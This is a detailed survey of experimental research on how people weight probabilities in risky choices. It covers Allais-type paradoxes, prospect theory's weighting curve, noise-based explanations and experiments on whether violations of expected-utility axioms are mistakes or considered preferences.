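If people counted every point of probability equally, an exchange of ten points for one would look equally good anywhere between 0 and 1. Economists and psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by offering the same exchange at different places on the scale. In many experiments, people give more weight to the first point above zero and the last point before certainty than to the points in between. But the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the prizes, how the experimenter presents the lotteries and the kind of answer people must give.

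### Kahneman and Tversky's questions

The best-known results come from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*. They gave students and university staff hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Here are three of their pairs:

| Safer option | Riskier option | People | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for sure | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400 | 72 | 82% | 18% |
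| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% | 83% |
| 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% | 65% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 66 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 66 | 27% | 73% |

The first pair is a common-consequence problem, in which both choices offer the same exchange of 33 points of probability for one. Most people refused it when the point at risk was the last one before certainty and accepted it when that point was the 34th. About 61% of participants did both.

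The other two pairs are common-ratio problems. In the last pair, the majority still switched when both chances became tiny, even though no option was certain, so a special liking for certainty can't explain the switch.

### A curve for the weights

To explain such choices, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated a weighting function. They asked 25 graduate students to compare hypothetical lotteries with a range of sure sums, and worked out the sum that each student found as good as each lottery. For a chance of winning $200, the median answers were:

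| Chance of $200 | Median value | Value added per point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $10.00 |
| 10% | $20 | $1.11 |
| 50% | $76 | $1.40 |
| 90% | $131 | $1.38 |
| 99% | $188 | $6.33 |
| 100% | $200 | $12.00 |

Someone who valued every point and every dollar equally would give $2 in each row of the last column. A person's utility of money could explain a steady rise or fall in that column, but it is harder to see how it could explain high values at both ends and low values in the middle.

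For gains, they fitted the answers with this function:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g controls how uneven the weights are, and g = 1 gives w(p) = p. Their median estimate was 0.61. We can use it to calculate what single points are worth at different places:

| Step | Weight of the step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.041 |
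| 0.99 to 1 | 0.088 |

Under the uniform measure, every point of probability would have a weight of 0.01. On this curve, the last point has about 17 times the weight of the 51st and ten times the weight of the 11th, which is the point at stake in Allais's second choice.

The ends of the curve depend on little data, since only a few of the lotteries had chances as extreme as 1% or 99%. Experiments of this type also generally use lotteries with only two outcomes, as Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) point out in the supplement to *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. Such lotteries can't show whether a weight depends on an outcome's rank, as rank-dependent utility requires. When they changed the ranks in their main experiment, which used three outcomes, they found no sign that the weights changed. The weights were still uneven, so the rank-dependent formula may rule out dominated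 choices without describing how people actually choose.

### Near certainty

Allais's own problem has the largest prizes and one of the strongest effects. Conlisk (1989), in *Three Variants on the Allais Example*, gave it to 236 students with the usual hypothetical prizes in the millions. About 44% chose A and D, 7% made the opposite switch to B and C, and the other 50% made choices consistent with expected utility.

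In one slight variant of the problem, Conlisk moved all four lotteries into the interior of the probability triangle, so that every option could pay any of the three prizes and no prize was certain. The exchange stayed the same, but the Allais pattern became much less common, as we would expect if the last step to certainty has an unusually large weight. Another variant tested the certainty effect against Machina's idea that indifference curves fan out across the whole triangle. The results favoured the certainty effect, at least if the curves are straight lines.

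Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, looked for the place where expected utility starts to fail. Suppose a lottery pays $10 with probability p and $30 otherwise. The experimenter looks for the chance q of $30, otherwise nothing, that a person finds equally good. If the utilities of $0, $10 and $30 are 0, u and 1, expected utility implies

q = 1 − p(1 − u)

Expected utility predicts a straight line, so each point of probability moved from $30 to $10 should lower q by the same amount, including the last point, which makes the $10 certain. In the experiment, this prediction fit choices well at probabilities away from certainty, but near certainty it failed for about 40% of the subjects.

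The kind of failure is a problem for Tversky and Kahneman's curve. The person is certain to get at least $10 for every p, so the extra weight that the curve gives to the last step to certainty has no effect. But her chance of $30 falls to zero as p rises to 1, and the curve also gives extra weight to points of probability near zero. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, q should drop from about 0.58 to 0.42 as p rises from 95% to 100%. Under expected utility with the same u, it would drop by only about 0.03. So the curve implies that a sure $10 looks unusually bad compared with a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30.

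Andreoni and Sprenger strongly rejected weights of this kind. They found the simplest explanation to be a direct preference for certainty, modelled with one utility function for sure outcomes and another for risky ones. In this model, as with the fixed bonus for certainty, a person can turn down a lottery that can't pay less than the sure sum. Their evidence suggests that some people value certainty itself, which no weighting function applied by rank can represent.

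By contrast, Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, found that the certainty effect was much less common than its reverse. They used lotteries from all over the probability triangle, mixed the options with a third lottery and recorded whether people's preferences changed. In the certainty effect, a person prefers the sure thing at first and the risky option after mixing. In the reverse effect, a person prefers the risky option at first and then, once nothing is certain, the mixture that contains the sure thing. In the 2020 version of the paper, the reverse effect was also more common when the third lottery changed and when the options moved slightly away from certainty.

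Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment tracked how a lottery's value changed as the lottery approached a sure payment, while Jain and Nielsen's counted reversals between pairs of options. Covering the whole triangle also gives less prominence to exchanges like Allais's, in which many points of probability move to the best prize for each point that moves to nothing. The pattern may be typical of those exchanges but not of choices near certainty.

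A preference for certainty is also easy to confuse with a dislike of ending up with nothing. In the classic problems, the sure option is usually the only one that cannot leave a person with nothing, so someone with that dislike would choose it even if she didn't care about certainty. An experimenter could separate the two motives by adding a small guaranteed payment to every option.

### Near zero

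Kahneman and Tversky also offered 72 people a choice between 5 pounds for sure and a 0.1% chance of 5,000 pounds, which have the same average payoff. 72% preferred the lottery. This could just mean that each extra pound is worth more to them than the last. The choice between a 0.2% chance of 3,000 and a 0.1% chance of 6,000 is better evidence, because we can compare it with the same people's choice between those prizes at 90% and 45%.

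On the 1992 curve, halving a 90% chance removes about 44% of its weight, while halving a 0.2% chance removes about 34%. The first tenth of a percentage point above zero adds about twice as much weight as the second. A person can therefore refuse to halve a 90% chance of winning for a larger prize, but agree to halve a 0.2% chance for the same prize increase.

Tversky and the economist Peter Wakker turned this into two general conditions in 1995. For a step of size s, and for a chance p such that p and p + s are not too close to the ends of the scale,

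w(s) ≥ w(p + s) − w(p)

1 − w(1 − s) ≥ w(p + s) − w(p)

Under the first condition, an increase in probability from 0 counts at least as much as an equal increase in the middle of the range. Under the second, the same is true of an increase to 1. Neither condition depends on a particular formula for w. Tversky and Wakker showed how to test both from choices, without first measuring how much people value money.

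Leland, Schneider and Wilcox (2019) tested how people's choices change as the chances shrink in stages. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reproduce the counts in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* When 137 people chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $40, for real money, 93% took the sure $30. The experimenters then scaled down both chances and presented the new choices in two layouts. The ordinary layout lists each lottery's prizes and chances. The other splits both lotteries into the same events, so people can see, for example, that both pay nothing 95% of the time.

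| Chances of $30 and $40 | Chose $30, ordinary layout | Chose $30, split layout |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 60% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% and 40% | 68% | 93% |
| 25% and 20% | 55% | 88% |
| 5% and 4% | 31% | 68% |

In the ordinary layout, people become steadily more willing to take the risk as the odds fall, and a majority takes it at the lowest odds. In the split layout, most people choose the $30 throughout. The probabilities are the same in both layouts, so one weighting function can't fit both sets of choices, and the weight of a small chance seems to depend on how people see it.

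### In the middle

In 1996, George Wu and Richard Gonzalez tested whether points count equally in the middle of the probability scale, using sets of choices they called ladders. Each rung of a ladder is a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery. Both lotteries include the same chance c of the middle prize, and only c changes from rung to rung. The safer lottery adds a further chance r of the middle prize, and the riskier one instead adds a somewhat lower chance q of the top prize.

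If the utilities of the three prizes are 0, u and 1, a person with rank-dependent preferences takes the riskier option when

w(q)(1 − u) > [w(r + c) − w(q + c)]u

Only the right-hand side depends on c. It contains the weight of the step from q + c to r + c. By changing c, the experimenter can move this step along the probability scale without changing its size. If more people take the riskier option on some rung, the step has less weight there. Allais's problem is a ladder with two rungs. On both, q is 10% and r is 11%, while c is 89% on the first and 0 on the second.

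Wu and Gonzalez found that people give equal increases in probability less weight as the probability rises to about 0.4, and more weight after that. The weighting function w is therefore curved in the middle, so choices depart from the uniform measure there as well as at impossibility and certainty. In 1998 they extended the method to other shifts, such as moving a common chance from the middle prize to the top one. They showed that if w is nonlinear, then somewhere in the probability triangle indifference curves must fan out as we move in one direction and fan in as we move in another. Whether an experimenter sees the Allais pattern or its opposite can therefore depend on which common outcome she changes.

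Others have found that people violate independence less often when all the lotteries lie inside the triangle. This is compatible with the ladders, because the differences in the middle are small. On the 1992 curve, the 60 points from 20% to 80% have a combined weight of only 0.35, with each point weighing roughly 0.005 to 0.009. The 20 points below them have 0.26, and the 20 above have 0.39. A person with these weights would often treat two equal steps in the middle almost alike, but would give each less weight than the uniform measure does.

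### Weights and log odds

The measured weights have a simple form on the log-odds scale. In 1999 Gonzalez and Wu asked ten people to value 165 lotteries each, which was enough to draw a separate curve for each person. They described the curves with a function that other researchers had already used:

w/(1 − w) = d × (p/(1 − p))^g

Taking logarithms gives

ln[w/(1 − w)] = g × ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln d

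The log odds of the weight are therefore a linear function of the log odds of the probability. The slope g measures how sharply a person distinguishes between probabilities, and d raises or lowers the whole curve. Expected utility is the case where g and d are both 1. For the median answers, g was about 0.44 and d about 0.77, though individual curves varied a lot.

For a person with these median values, multiplying the odds of winning by 10 multiplies the odds of the weight by only about 2.8. The first percentage point of probability adds 0.093 to the weight, the 51st adds 0.004 and the last adds 0.147. The 1992 function is close to a straight line on this scale, with a slope between about 0.52 and 0.60 for probabilities from 1% to 99%.

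So michaelsullivan's suggestion that log odds matter for choices is partly true as a description of how people behave. But people with these weights don't value a step in proportion to its length in log odds. The last step to certainty is infinitely long in log odds, but its measured weight is well below 1. Equal distances in log odds also add different amounts of weight. For the median person, moving from even odds to 10 to 1 adds about 0.24, while moving from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1 adds about 0.17.

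Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney showed in 2012 that the same kind of line fits many other judgements, including people's estimates of how often something occurs. This common pattern resembles Hobson's idea that people have a single sense of distance between probabilities for beliefs and choices. But the line's slope and the point where people neither overstate nor understate a probability varied between tasks, even for the same person, so a curve fitted to someone's answers to one set of questions may not predict their answers to another.

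### How common are the patterns?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reexamined data from 81 experiments with common-consequence problems that include a sure option. Their analysis of common-ratio problems covers 143 designs. An experiment shows the standard effect if significantly more people reverse their choice in Allais's direction than in the opposite one.

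| Result | Common-consequence experiments | Common-ratio designs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard effect | 38 (47%) | 85 (59%) |
| No clear effect | 27 (33%) | 43 (30%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 (20%) | 15 (10%) |

These shares describe what experimenters chose to test, so they don't tell us how often people would show the effect in everyday choices. The individual experiments are more informative. Huck and Müller (2012) tested a representative Dutch sample as well as students, with large and small prizes. Fan (2002) kept the prizes small and varied how close the middle prize was to the top one. Starmer (1992) and Blavatskyy (2013) used riskier options with equal chances of the top prize and nothing. An earlier manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues lists their results, with top prizes converted into 2010 dollars:

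| Experiment | People | Top prize | Middle prize as share of top | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample | 401 | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 0.2 | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample | 501 | $28, hypothetical | 0.2 | 15% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample | 524 | $28, real | 0.2 | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller, students | 74 | $28, real | 0.2 | 7% | 1% |
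| Fan | 202 | $6, real | 0.2 | 4% | 7% |
| Fan | 202 | $6, real | 0.9 | 27% | 10% |
| Starmer | 124 | $17, real | 0.4 | 9% | 27% |
| Blavatskyy | 70 | $34, real | 0.4 | 4% | 44% |

In the Dutch sample, the size of the prize mattered much more than whether it was real. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that doubling a real prize raises the share choosing A and D by about three percentage points, while doubling a hypothetical prize raises it by about one. Making prizes hypothetical adds roughly ten points in their regression, but this estimate is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same article.

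Large real prizes are expensive, so few experimenters have used them. *How Real is Hypothetical?* finds that departures from expected utility become more common as the real stakes in Allais's problem rise. People's choices over large hypothetical prizes also predicted their choices over large real prizes better than their choices over small real prizes did. The original results therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because the millions in prizes were hypothetical.

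The share choosing A and D also depends on how the lotteries are described. In the regression, it is about 14 percentage points higher when they are described as plain lists of prizes and probabilities than when they are described in stages or as frequencies. Conlisk gave 212 students a version of Allais's problem that described the lotteries in stages, with the same hypothetical millions. Only 11% chose A and D, while 17% chose B and C.

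### Why small prizes can hide uneven weights

Blavatskyy and colleagues note that expected utility correctly describes more than nine in ten students in some of these experiments, and count this as a success. But as with squared probabilities, consistent choices don't rule out uneven weights. Someone with the 1992 weights chooses A and D in Allais's problem only if her utility of the middle prize is between about 0.68 and 0.95. Below that range she chooses B and D, like many expected utility maximisers.

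An extra dollar is worth nearly as much at $28 as at $6, so with those prizes the utility of the middle prize is close to 0.2. Someone with that utility should take the riskier option both times, whether or not her weights are even. Fan raised the middle prize to nine tenths of the top prize, which is in the range where choices can reveal uneven weights. The share choosing A and D rose from 4% to 27%, even though the top prize was still worth only $6.

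This also helps to explain why prizes in the millions produce the Allais pattern more often than small sums do. For someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility, $1 million has a utility of about 0.71, which is inside the range. Tversky and Kahneman's own utility function raises every sum of money to the power 0.88, which gives $1 million a utility of only 0.24. That is below the range, and a person with their median estimates would choose B and D in Allais's original problem. Their estimates do fit the pair with 2,400 and 2,500 pounds, where the middle prize has a utility of about 0.96.

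No utility of money can explain the reverse pattern with these weights. In Blavatskyy's experiment, the first choice was between a sure middle prize and a lottery with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing. The second was between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top one. Choosing B and C requires

1 − w(0.75) < w(0.50) − w(0.25)

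The 1992 curve gives the last quarter of the probability scale a weight of 0.43 and the second quarter a weight of 0.13. Yet 44% of the participants chose B and C. If these participants weight probabilities by rank at all, they must give the last quarter less weight than the second.

A more likely explanation is that people compare chances by how similar they look. In Allais's second choice, people ignore the small difference between 11% and 10% and choose the larger prize. In Blavatskyy's version, the safer option doubles the chance of winning, which is hard to overlook. On this account, the Allais pattern depends partly on how similar the two low chances are, not only on where they fall on the scale. Most of the classic problems use low chances that look alike, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

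### Preference or noise?

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice, and these errors can look like uneven weights. Suppose everyone in a group follows expected utility and slightly prefers the safer option, but errors lead 20% to choose the riskier one. In a common-ratio problem that divides both chances by four, the difference in expected utility is also divided by four. If the errors are as large as before and follow a bell curve, about 42% will now choose the riskier option. Around 33% of the group will show the common reversal, switching from the safer option to the riskier one, and 12% will switch the other way.

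Suppose people sometimes choose in error, but each person is at least as likely to choose the option she prefers as the other one. If a share S of the group chooses the safer option in the first question, then at least 2S − 1 must prefer it. An expected utility maximiser has the same preference in the second question, so at least half of these people should choose the safer option again. The share of the whole group choosing it in the second question should therefore be at least S − 0.5, with no further assumption about the errors.

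| Pair of choices | Chose safer at first | Least share errors allow in the second | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 or 2,500 pounds | 82% | 32% | 17% |
| 3,000 or 4,000 pounds | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| 3,000 or 6,000 pounds | 86% | 36% | 27% |
| $30 or $40, down to 5% and 4%, ordinary layout | 93% | 43% | 31% |
| $30 or $40, down to 5% and 4%, split layout | 93% | 43% | 68% |

Errors of this kind could account for the choices in Kahneman and Tversky's most famous common-ratio pair. They account much less well for the common-consequence pair in the first row and for the choices between tiny chances in the ordinary layout. The third row is less clear, because only 66 people answered those questions. Errors are enough to explain the choices in the split layout.

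McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that without strong assumptions about noise, we can infer little about people's underlying preferences from the existing choices. Instead of asking participants to choose between two options, they asked what prize would make the options equally good, first at high chances and then at proportionally lower ones. Errors should push participants' answers up about as often as down, so they should roughly cancel out when we compare the two valuations.

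The 1992 estimates imply that about 2,270 pounds for certain is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000 pounds. If both chances are divided by four, a 25% chance of about 3,535 pounds is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility implies the same sum in both cases. McGranaghan and colleagues tested 900 people online and found no systematic preference of this kind. They also gave the participants ordinary choices and showed how noise could produce the familiar pattern.

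Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuation tests are themselves biased, and that they lack predictive power under standard assumptions about expected utility. Bias can arise, for example, when an error changes the utility of an option by a fixed amount. Dividing the chances by four makes the error's effect on the stated prize four times as large. Because each extra dollar adds less utility, an error that raises the stated prize changes it by more dollars than an equal error that lowers it. The average answer can therefore be higher at low chances even for an expected utility maximiser. The median answer doesn't have this particular problem.

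Other economists use response times to gauge how strong a preference is, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong one. Some report common-ratio and common-consequence preferences in individuals that noise alone can't explain. A group can contain many such people and still show no average effect if others lean the opposite way.

The form of the question may also change the preference itself. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, asked people to choose between the usual options, price them or rate how happy they would be with them. The answers and their consistency differed systematically between tasks. People may concentrate on the money when pricing a lottery, but on whichever feature differs most when choosing between two. If so, choices and valuations could disagree even without noise.

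McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later studied common-ratio and common-consequence problems together in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, using a wide range of prizes and probabilities. They found regular departures from expected utility that leading alternative theories don't predict. Most of those theories treat the two effects as general features of a person's preferences, but the paper's 2024 draft reports that the effects vary with the numbers in the problem and differ considerably between people. The 2026 version proposes a new model based on a lottery's "upside potential".

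## Are the Allais choices considered preferences or errors?

When Allais tried his problem on Savage, Savage chose A and D and so broke his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how he then convinced himself that he had made an error. Savage described his reasoning in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and compared what the options would pay on each one. With the usual prizes, the comparison looks like this:

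| Ticket | Choosing A or B | Choosing C or D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million or nothing | $1 million or nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million or $5 million | $1 million or $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million either way | Nothing either way |

Since the options differ only on the first 11 tickets, Savage asked himself whether he would want $1 million for sure or a 10/11 chance of $5 million if he knew that one of those tickets would be drawn. He wanted the sure million, so he kept A and changed D to C. He couldn't have worked out which choice to change from the table alone, because someone who would rather have the 10/11 chance should keep D and change A to B.

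The rule behind the table is Savage's sure-thing principle. He introduced it with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought people accepted this principle more readily than almost any other principle of choice that goes beyond logic. Richard Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later showed that it requires that buying the property not affect who wins. Allais's problem meets this condition, because choosing a gamble doesn't affect which ticket is drawn.

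### Does the table remove an error or hide a reason?

Savage compared himself to a man who orders a radio with his new car because it adds so little to the total price. *The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010) quotes the passage, in which the man realises his mistake when he reflects that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car. Just as the car's price made the radio's price look small, the 89 losing tickets in C and D can make the difference between an 11% chance and a 10% chance look too small to matter.

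This explains well how somebody might choose D carelessly. But it works less well against Allais, who thought a person should judge a lottery as a whole. The main attraction of A is that it pays $1 million on every ticket. We can see this only by reading down the whole table, whereas Savage compared the options one row at a time. His method leaves nothing out only if the value of an option can be built up row by row, which Allais denied.

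Savage could reply that he looked at the gambles in a new way and no longer wanted D, rather than simply applying his axiom. That is a reason to trust his second choice more than his first, but another person could look at the same table, notice that only A pays a prize on every row, and feel surer of A and D. The experiments with split layouts showed that the way lotteries are presented affects what people choose, so we still need a reason to think that one presentation is better than the other.

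Dietrich and colleagues defend Savage against another criticism, which is based on Broome's work and applies to arguments that assume people can use reasoning to meet the requirements of rationality. Noticing that two preferences conflict doesn't tell a person what to prefer instead, but Savage could also rely on his preference about the first 11 tickets. This doesn't show that everyone who chooses A and D has a consistent underlying preference. Some people may have no settled preference until they see the table, a possibility that The Big Questions also raises.

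### What would make the choices an error?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) call a choice a mistake if the person would not have made it had she known that it violated an axiom. If most Allais choices are mistakes in this sense, they give us no reason to think that the last point of probability deserves extra weight, just as a common slip in long division gives us no reason to change the rules of division.

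If a person understands the argument and still chooses A and D, we have better evidence that these choices reflect her preferences. That doesn't settle whether her preferences are reasonable, because someone can understand an argument and be wrong to reject it. The paid switches, for example, leave her equally worse off whether or not she knows Savage's argument.

Some economists think that people's considered choices should count for more than this. In 2010 Itzhak Gilboa proposed calling a choice irrational only if the person who made it would want to change it after someone explained the problem to her. But someone who never understands the explanation will pass this test. Mongin takes up a suggestion by Allais that experiments could help define rationality. Researchers would first identify people who seem rational from the reasons they give, and then see which rules those people accept.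 The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that only philosophical debate can settle what is rational.

### Showing people the arguments

In the 1960s, many defenders of expected utility thought reasonable people would accept the axioms once somebody explained them properly. MacCrimmon (1968) tested this by discussing several axioms with people in free-form conversations. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, describe the weaknesses of this early research: few participants, little or no money at stake, and experimenters who often guided the discussion. A participant might agree with an expert just to be polite.

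Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to answer a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes, showed them a written argument for choosing differently, and then asked them to choose again. The Allais pattern was still the most common.

A recent experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated this test with 147 people and real payments of about €13 on average. Participants whose choices violated the sure-thing principle, in either direction, read Savage's argument. Those whose choices respected it read an argument for A and D. The results were:

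| First pair of choices | Argument they read | People | Changed to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Respected the principle | Allais's | 87 | 31 (36%) |

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but more people read Allais's, so the total number who respected the principle only fell from 87 to 86. The violations became much more one-sided, and by the end 50 people had made the Allais choices and only 11 had made the opposite switch to B and C.

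Savage's argument worked best on people who had started with B and C. Of those who had started with the Allais choices, A and D, 17 repeated them and 16 switched to consistent ones. The difference makes sense if people need a reason to keep a choice once someone has challenged it. Allais gave a reason for choosing A and D, but nobody seems to have proposed a similar one for B and C.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that everyone who chooses A and D would agree with Savage after a little thought. It is only weak evidence for the opposite view, because each person read only an argument against their own choices, which may have pushed both groups to switch. In a separate experiment, however, people who read both arguments changed their choices about as often as people who read one.

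### Letting people choose the axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know whether people would endorse the axioms before seeing how they applied to particular lotteries. They ran their main experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. Participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. They could have the rule applied to a later choice for them, or make that choice themselves.
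2. They chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters had picked these lotteries to produce as many violations as possible.
3. They saw each case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the experimenters also included the reverse of each axiom. Under the reverse of independence, a person who prefers X to Y should prefer a chance of Y to the same chance of X.

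In the first stage, 83% selected independence and 14% selected its reverse. For branch independence, 82% selected the rule and 15% its reverse. Branch independence is the sure-thing principle applied to lotteries with known chances, and choosing A and D violates it directly. But selecting a rule did not make people any more likely to follow it. Three quarters of those who selected independence later violated it at least once.

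This is what they did when they saw the conflicts, as shares of all violations of rules they had selected. The last two rows come from a follow-up with 500 people online:

| Rule | Violations | Left everything unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
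| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Reverse of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed both. Across all six axioms tested in the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms can be mistakes, but do not claim that they always are.

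The branch independence result is closest to Savage's experience. Since only one question tested this rule, the 22 violations came from 22 people. About 12 of them changed their choices, 9 left the conflict unresolved, and none gave up the rule. The group is small, and some of its members may have made the opposite of the Allais choices.

The evidence that people were correcting mistakes is weaker for independence. Online, people changed their choices to fit the reverse rule as often as they did to fit independence, even though almost nobody would defend the reverse rule, so some of them were probably following whatever rule they were shown. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). A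 test score is a crude way to identify the thoughtful people whose judgement Mongin would like to consult, but the high scorers didn't clearly side with Savage.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, allowing for the fact that each person made several decisions. People corrected violations of the real rule significantly more often than violations of its reverse for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity. The other says that someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for this second axiom with 451 new participants. For independence and branch independence, they found no evidence that people saw their violations as mistakes. (With Nielsen and Rehbeck's own method, there was a difference for branch independence, but it rests on 22 violations of the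 rule and 8 of its reverse.)

These violations are not necessarily preferences. Stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom, with 90% selecting it, yet people left about half of their violations of it uncorrected. Hardly anyone would defend taking a plainly worse lottery, so many of them must have misunderstood or not wanted to make the effort. Bayle and colleagues also suspect that people find it hard to see violations of rules that involve mixing lotteries. People who leave their Allais choices unchanged could be doing so for the same reasons.

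### Are more violations deliberate?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. They say the standard axioms look especially sensible next to a set of absurd rules. Also, only people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it got a chance to revise, so the design didn't count people who had rejected it from the start as violating it on purpose.

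In their own experiment, with 237 people in Bonn, they left out the reverse rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". Participants could revise every decision and saw all the choices relevant to an axiom together. The lotteries were chosen so that a person might have a reason to break the axiom, such as avoiding regret. Only 40% of participants endorsed branch independence at the start, compared with 82% in Ohio, and about 40% violated it at least once.

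Herweg and colleagues count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Across the four axioms they tested, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence taken separately.

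This definition can overstate how many people break an axiom on purpose. Someone who didn't understand branch independence might decline to use it, break it by accident and then click through the last stage without changing anything. She would count as an intentional violator, although she never considered the argument for the axiom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, declining to use the axiom would have excluded her from the results for it. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they treat people who don't engage with the question.

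Other studies have found more support for the axioms. Benjamin and colleagues (2021), cited by Herweg and colleagues, showed people the same final chances as a single draw and as a draw in stages. When people saw that their answers to the two versions differed, they revised them, on average, in the direction that independence requires. In several experiments that let people reconsider without explaining any axiom, choices also tended to become more consistent with expected utility.

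The Allais choices are probably errors for some people and considered preferences for others. We can't tell from the experiments how large each group is, because the results vary with the argument people hear, the lotteries they see and how researchers interpret silence. Evidence that the choices are more than noise doesn't show that they are considered preferences, because most people could be making a mistake in the same direction.

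### Uneven weights from uncertainty about value

Another way to investigate whether uneven weighting is an error is to look for its cause. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to value lotteries and then say how sure they were of their valuations. People who were less sure responded less to changes in the chance of winning. Enke and Graeber suggest that people pull their answers towards a middling value when they find a problem hard.

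We can see how this could produce the Allais choices with a simple example. Suppose a person has no trouble with a chance of 0 or 1, but for any chance p in between she moves 30% of the way towards one half. Her weights are then

w(p) = 0.7p + 0.15

A 99% chance gets a weight of 0.843, so the step from 99% to 100% is worth 0.157 to her, while the step from 10% to 11% is worth only 0.007. If she applies these weights by rank, as in Quiggin's formula, she chooses A and D whenever her utility of $1 million is between about 0.58 and 0.97. She can make these choices without any special liking for certainty, because a sure thing is easier for her to value than anything else.

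If this is why people choose A and D, the extra weight on the last point doesn't seem to be a considered attitude to risk. A person who learned that she was marking down a 99% chance because she found it hard to think about would have a reason to correct for this. But she is unsure how much a 99% chance of $1 million is worth to her, not what the probability is, and we can't say that her answer is too low without first deciding what the right answer is. An expected utility maximiser would say 0.99 times the utility of $1 million, but that assumes the uniform measure.

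### The same patterns without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, avoided this problem by using tasks that have a right answer. For each lottery he built a riskless "mirror". For a 10% chance of $25, the mirror paid 10% of $25 for certain, so it was worth exactly $2.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that people will value the lottery at about $3.70, because they give too much weight to a small chance. Oprea found that people misvalued the mirrors in the same way, often by as much as they misvalued the lotteries. People who misvalued the mirrors most also tended to misvalue the lotteries most. He concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something presented in pieces.

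Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of the participants made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions. This group also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. The other quarter valued mirrors at about what the mirrors paid, but their valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

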